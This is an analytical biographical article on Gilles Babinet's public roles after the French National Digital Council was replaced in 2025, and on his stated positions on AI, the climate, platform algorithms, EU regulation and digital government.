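Another speaker at the hearing, the journalist Laurent Guimier, was not sure whether journalists were the army Babinet had in mind. He pointed out that the press had always acted as an intermediary between institutions and citizens. Vincent Champain, who heads a think tank on long-term policy, called the cafés an interesting way to inform the public about AI, a smaller claim that is easier to defend on the evidence so far.

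### The replacement of the council

On 12 June 2025, eight days after that hearing, Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital affairs, announced at the VivaTech trade fair that a new council would succeed the National Digital Council. This would end Babinet's time as co-president. ActuIA's *The National Council for AI and Digital Technology Takes Over from CNNum* names the new co-chairs as Anne Bouverot, who had co-chaired Babinet's AI committee and been Macron's special envoy for the AI Action Summit, and Guillaume Poupard, a former head of the national cybersecurity agency. Babinet was to extend Café IA, which had been the AI committee's first recommendation, across the country.

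The change took another three months to complete. In a July press release, Groupe SOS (2025), a group of social enterprises, still described the National Digital Council in the present tense. The government issued the decree for its successor, the AI and Digital Council, on 4 September and appointed the members on 8 September.

The legal change was smaller than the announcement suggested. The new decree amended the decree of 8 December 2017 that governed the old council, as a decree of 13 February 2021 had done when Babinet and Mercadal-Delasalles took over. The new body has a similar mix of experts and parliamentarians, and the same minister oversees it.

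The council's purpose changed more. Groupe SOS describes the old council's task as questioning "the relationship of humans to the digital", which is close to what Mercadal-Delasalles told deputies in 2021. The new council's first duty is to provide information and advice to guide the government's decisions, according to the French AI and Digital Council's *The AI and Digital Council*. It also helps prepare France's positions in Europe and internationally, and the government may consult it on any draft digital law. These duties brought the council back much closer to its work of 2011.

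The Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique has two co-chairs and 15 members, all unpaid. Three members represent other advisory bodies, four are parliamentarians and eight are experts. Neither Babinet nor Mercadal-Delasalles is on the list of members the council has published. It is unclear why the government kept neither of them.

### His roles in late 2026

Biographies that call Babinet co-president of the National Digital Council are out of date. The last official record of him in that post is from the hearing of 4 June 2025.

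The only public role he is known to have received since then is the mission to extend Café IA, and the evidence for it is the announcement of 12 June 2025. The programme was still running in early 2026, when ANCT was taking orders for its kits, but this does not show that Babinet was still leading it. He may also still be Digital Champion. The chairman of the foreign affairs committee introduced him under that title on 4 June 2025, but may have taken it from Babinet's own biography. No dated source shows that he has a teaching post in late 2026.

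## Books and stated positions on AI, platforms and regulation

Babinet has published at least six books since 2014, and their subjects follow his career fairly closely. The broadest are *L'Ère numérique, un nouvel âge de l'humanité* (2014), which treats digital technology as the start of a new age for humanity, and *Big Data : penser l'homme et le monde autrement* (2015), which considers how very large data sets change the way people understand themselves and the world. *Transformation digitale* (2016) is about companies and the rise of platforms, which his eCAC40 ranking also covers. *Refondre les politiques publiques avec le numérique* (2020) is about remaking public policy with digital tools. *Comment les hippies, Dieu et la science ont inventé Internet* (2023) is a history of the ideas behind the internet, including counterculture and religion as well as science.

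*Green IA* came out on 27 March 2024, two weeks after the generative AI committee's report.

### AI and the climate

In *Green IA*, Babinet (2024) argues that AI, often criticised for its growing carbon footprint, could be the best ally of the environmental transition. The climate and biodiversity depend on many factors, some acting at once and others in sequence, and he thinks AI's strength is its ability to make trade-offs among them cheaply. He looks for better energy efficiency, better-timed maintenance and lower production in transport, supply chains, agriculture, energy, the circular economy and services. He also accepts that people will have to consume less, but believes that new forms of travel, work and housing could improve their lives.

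Eight weeks before the book appeared, Babinet gave figures for one version of this idea at a Sciences Po seminar. According to Cevipof-OFCE's record of the session, *L’intelligence artificielle* (2024), he said that offices are in use 10% of the time and cars 6%. For cars, that is a little under an hour and a half a day. A self-driving car shared by subscribers could run for much longer, so fewer cars could provide the same trips. This would first require combining data from systems that don't normally share it, which Babinet called "welding" and thought language models made much easier.

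He offered the figures as a point about productivity, and they don't translate directly into emissions. If shared cars ran 30% of the time, a fifth as many cars would be enough, which would save steel and factory energy. But a petrol car causes most of its emissions on the road, and sharing it doesn't reduce those unless trips become shorter or the car carries more people. Cars driving empty to their next passenger would add to the distance driven, and cheap rides might lead people to take the train less.

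Babinet also gave the example of steelmakers, which he expected to earn a significant part of their value from recycling in 2030. This would require them to track the metal through its whole life. He also wanted the heavy industries around Dunkirk to pool their data. David Forest, who teaches law at the Sorbonne, objected that different kinds of data come under different legal regimes, and that tracing carbon could expose business secrets.

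The other difficulty is AI's own energy consumption. CESE (2024) found that AI's use of electricity, water and rare metals was clearly growing but still a marginal share of the total. It also credited AI with helping to manage traffic and heat buildings. Elsewhere CESE put AI at 0.03% of world electricity use and expected generative AI to increase that share, so the figure is now too old to be reassuring. *Les principaux défis à relever pour favoriser la performance environnementale de l'IA* (2025), from the French computer-science research institute Inria, accepts that AI can help cut emissions but warns of significant harm from large-scale systems. Inria puts digital technology as a whole at about 3% of world emissions, and rising fast.

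Jacques Priol, who runs a consultancy on public data, objects more bluntly in *Le service public à l’épreuve de l’intelligence artificielle* (Agnoux, Theuret and colleagues, 2025) that in many cases the most frugal AI is the one nobody uses. Babinet's case holds only if the savings he expects are larger than what the systems consume. That is hard to establish because the emissions AI avoids, unlike a data centre's electricity use, can't be metered and have to be estimated against a world without AI.

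Babinet also has a financial interest in the answer, because he co-founded Urbantech Ventures, a venture-capital fund for AI and the environment in infrastructure. His course at the business school HEC Paris covers degrowth and the critique of "techno-solutionism" alongside the technology, so it is more even-handed than the book's thesis might suggest.

### A change of mind about the internet

According to the Assemblée nationale, Babinet opened his evidence to the foreign affairs committee on 4 June 2025 by admitting that he had long been wrong to believe the internet would strengthen democracy. In the 1990s, after the fall of the Berlin Wall, many people expected the whole world to become democratic, and the American columnist Thomas Friedman argued that the internet would help. Babinet said that events around 2010 had gradually reversed this view, and that he too had changed his mind.

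Two days earlier he had told an inquiry into TikTok's effects on minors that democracy was incompatible with social networks as they stood. He later said that trolls took the sentence out of context and that he received thousands of angry comments calling him an enemy of democracy. He blamed the platforms' business model, which relies on advertising and therefore on traffic, because quarrels bring traffic. He cited Stanford research in which hateful posts were amplified six to eight times as much as reasoned ones, but he didn't name the studies, so the figure is hard to check.

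Babinet still valued social networks as an alternative source of news at a time when a few owners control the media. He firmly opposed any ban on pseudonyms, which he regards as an almost constitutional protection, but he wants people to have a digital identity for public services.

He was more combative about foreign interference. He said that a country could run massive disinformation and counter-disinformation campaigns for the price of one fighter jet, and that France should equip itself to do so. He thought defenders had the advantage because they share their tools while attackers must hide theirs. Vincent Champain, the think-tank president who spoke beside him, thought attack was generally easier. Babinet's own example from Mali supports Champain's view, because Russian trolls had spread disinformation there without an equivalent French response, with disastrous results.

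### Letting users choose their algorithm

Babinet's most specific proposal was for what he calls interchangeable algorithms, which would let users keep the same account and contacts on a platform but replace the program that ranks what they see. He complained that Twitter (now X) showed him only far-right political posts, although he does not hold those views, and that he could not find out why. The company answered such questions by pointing to ranking code it had published, which he said was obsolete.

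Bluesky, a rival to X, already works much like this. Anyone can run a feed service. When a user opens one of these feeds, Bluesky requests an ordered list of posts from the service, then fetches and displays them. Users can switch between feeds, such as one with only posts about astronomy and another with the most popular posts among their friends. Mastodon, his other example, fits less well. Its home feed normally shows posts from the accounts a person follows in chronological order, and the user mainly chooses the server, the app and the filters.

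He wanted a new part of the Digital Services Act to impose this on the large platforms. The act already requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, and the largest must offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The act doesn't require them to accept an outsider's algorithm.

Champain observed that alternatives such as Bluesky struggle to attract users. This is less of a problem for Babinet's proposal, because a legal duty would bring the choice to platforms people already use. Laurent Mazaury, a centrist deputy, raised a harder problem, though not as an objection to the proposal. He wondered whether the cause was human nature, since people are drawn to whatever shocks or annoys them. More than twenty years earlier, he had worked on a good-news television programme that flopped. If he is right, many users would keep the default ranking or pick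 one that angers them even more. Babinet's proposal would help people who want a calmer feed, but it might do little to reduce polarisation.

Babinet thought it was too late for Europe to solve the problem by building its own conventional social networks, and cited the failure of Qwant, the French search engine meant to compete with Google. He said networks built around AI might give European companies another opening if they had access to more capital and a single set of rules. Doctolib, the medical-appointments company, had to start again in Germany after succeeding in France. Babinet contrasted this with American start-ups, which he said had a unified market because US states could not legislate on the internet. He was wrong about the states, since California, for example, has its own online privacy law, but the United States is still a far easier market to enter all at once.

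### Fines that companies can afford

In June 2025 Babinet thought the European Commission was afraid to use its powers. He said it had "le marteau qui tremble" (a trembling hammer) and hesitated to impose the DSA's fines because of the confrontation with the United States, whose vice-president, J. D. Vance, kept accusing Europe of censorship. At the 2024 seminar he had already said that competition authorities could not take on the largest companies without political support, and that Europe would have to accept a clash with the Americans.

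Babinet also thought the fines were too small. He told the deputies that when a regulator fines one of the American giants, its share price rises the same day because investors are relieved at the amount. He wanted courts to impose even larger fines on companies that appeal and lose, so that they would no longer gain from hiring good lawyers to cause delays. Christine Engrand, an independent deputy, asked whether financial coercion was the only solution. Babinet had already called for public education and for citizens to help assess content, but in reply he again insisted on fines large enough to deter companies.

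One of his examples was the cookie banner, which makes agreeing much easier than refusing. In 2011 his council had favoured even looser rules on cookies. By early 2013 he wanted to close the CNIL for regulating too much, but in 2025 he complained that regulators did too little.

### Does regulation help innovation?

Babinet trusts law more than corporate ethics. He told the Sciences Po seminar that ethics committees favour capital, because they go only as far as a company will accept and never beyond its interests. He thought the foundations of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, were sound, but said that complying with it had cost very small firms so much that the EU had lost a percentage point of GDP. The record gives no source for this estimate.

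In October 2025 he made a more general claim in *From healthcare to finance, AI is redrawing the fabric of society*, a marketing interview for the Swiss bank Lombard Odier. He said that studies by economists such as Michael Porter show that regulation "can actually accelerate the positive effects of innovation", and he called the American decision not to regulate AI "a strategic error".

Porter's argument, which he put forward in 1991 and developed with Claas van der Linde in 1995, was about environmental rules. They argued that pollution is often material or energy that a company has bought and then wasted. A strict rule makes managers look for that waste, and the savings can cover part or all of the cost of complying. Later research supports the claim that such rules prompt innovation more strongly than the claim that they make companies more competitive.

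Only part of this applies to AI. A company that documents its training data, or tests a recruitment system for discrimination, does not recover anything it was wasting. It may catch faults earlier, and a hospital may be more willing to buy a system that has passed the tests, but these gains are less certain than a lower fuel bill. Porter also wanted rules that set a goal and let companies choose the method, whereas much of the AI Act prescribes the method, with duties of risk management, record-keeping and documentation. Babinet acknowledged in the interview that European regulation can appear "overly bureaucratic", which is a serious defect by Porter's standards.

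Babinet named Mistral, LightOn and Kyutai in France, Aleph Alpha in Germany and iGenius in Italy as evidence of Europe's vitality. All five existed before the AI Act came into force in August 2024, so they show that Europe can produce AI developers, but not that the law helped.

Babinet also complains, more practically, that data-protection enforcement in the EU is fragmented. He objected in 2024 that Ireland and France applied the GDPR very differently, and in 2025 that the EU had 27 data-protection authorities. A case for uniform rules and firm enforcement against the largest companies would be easier to defend than the broad claim about innovation, and wouldn't depend on Porter.

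### Specialised systems and "quasi-messianic" talk

Babinet told Lombard Odier that AI for highly specific domains matters most. He said it was already producing results in healthcare, sustainable finance and cybersecurity, and named Owkin and BioNTech as companies using AI to speed up biomedical research. He complained that investors were putting their money into general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which use a lot of energy.

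The energy argument is the stronger of the two, because a small model that does one job usually needs much less computing power than a large one that can do thousands. In their proposals for the public sector, Agnoux and Theuret also prefer light, specialised models for tasks such as classifying documents and answering simple questions.

Later developments have counted against his view of what AI can do. In 2026 general-purpose models solved long-open problems in mathematics and found many serious software flaws, although cybersecurity was one of the three fields he had picked for specialised systems. Specialised tools remain useful, but many are now built on general-purpose models, so money spent on the general model often goes towards the specialised product too.

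At the 2024 seminar he had argued nearly the reverse, saying that language models owed their effectiveness to a large mass of data "pas du tout spécialisées" (not at all specialised) and beat conventional weather forecasting as a result. But the AI systems that were outperforming conventional forecasts by then, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, were not language models, and their developers had trained them on decades of weather records. His example therefore supports the position he took in 2025.

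In the bank's interview he described a "quasi-messianic discourse" about models that surpass humans in all areas, and named Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk as its promoters. His comment is about how people talk about such models and is not evidence that they can't be built.

Babinet told the deputies in June 2025 that AI was the greatest upheaval civilisation had ever faced, and that even if the technology stopped advancing, it would eventually bring unprecedented productivity. He had been more cautious at the seminar sixteen months earlier, where he said that there could be no revolution without productivity gains and that the digital economy had shown none since the late 1990s. He noted that the combustion engine had taken fifty years to spread through society. Céline Antonin, an economist at OFCE, replied that the gains from AI were appearing unusually fast. She cited a study in which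 generative AI raised productivity by 14% from the first month among staff who advised small businesses.

Most of the dangers Babinet talks about are social and political: disinformation, distrust of the state, and effects on how people think. At the seminar he also mentioned "black swans", cases that are missing from a system's data. None of these dangers involves people losing control of AI. His clearest known statement on catastrophic risk is still the one he made to Paris councillors in March 2024, that nobody could yet tell whether the experts calling for a moratorium were right. "Quasi-messianic" sounds more dismissive, but he could see the enthusiasm as religious and still not know whether the danger is real.

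### AI inside the state

The day after the 2025 hearing, Babinet gave Émilie Agnoux an interview for the report on public services that she and Johan Theuret were editing. He said that some officials were already using generative AI without telling anyone and without rules, which risked leaking data. He thought AI was bound to spread because budgets were tight and people expected a lot from public services, and that it could change the state's habit of working in separate, top-down departments.

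The report's other contributors give reasons to doubt that this will be quick or painless. Priol wrote that only 21 of 250 local-government AI projects that the Observatoire Data Publica studied between September 2023 and December 2024 had gone into production. The tools have improved a great deal since then. Marius Bertolucci, a management researcher, described VioGén, a Spanish system that helps police assess the danger to victims of domestic violence. Officers can change its assessment, but they follow it in 95% of cases. In 2018 an officer using the system classed a woman as low risk although she had a recording of her ex-husband's death threats, and a judge relied on the same assessment.

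Babinet wanted a chief technology officer who would report directly to the prime minister and meet him once a month. He cited the AI committee's estimate that France needed €5 billion of public investment a year for five years. He also wanted the state to move money from proprietary software to open source, and to ban some tools, such as Microsoft's.

Babinet's statements on cloud computing are hard to reconcile. In 2021 he defended the freedom to use the largest cloud companies, even for health data. On 4 June 2025 Sophia Chikirou, a deputy of the radical left, asked him why France kept sensitive public data, including health data, on American-owned servers. He answered that where data was stored had no effect on platforms' algorithms and that he saw no problem. The next day he called the choice of a sovereign cloud a major issue. His view of industrial policy has also changed. In 2021 he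 called for a strong policy on microprocessors, but in 2024 he told a seminar that making chips in Europe again was unrealistic, arguing that Airbus was the only success in seventy years of European industrial plans.

He also described his "Swiss army" of citizens to Agnoux in more detail, now calling it a cyber-reserve. Its members would improve the state's digital services, promote respectful behaviour online, look for foreign interference, support cyberdefence and help people who struggle with digital tools. He feared that algorithms would otherwise create a "méta-bureaucratie" that breeds resentment and weakens democracy. The armed forces ministry already had a digital reserve, in which each volunteer signs a contract for a set number of days. That is a workable model for recruitment, but less useful for his idea of citizens who are independent of the state. Better-designed software would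 also not be enough in a case like VioGén, where officers can overrule the system but seldom do.

The report lists Babinet as president of the Café IA mission, and he told Agnoux that its target was two million people by 2027. If twenty people attended each session, meeting that target on the original budget would leave only €100 per session.
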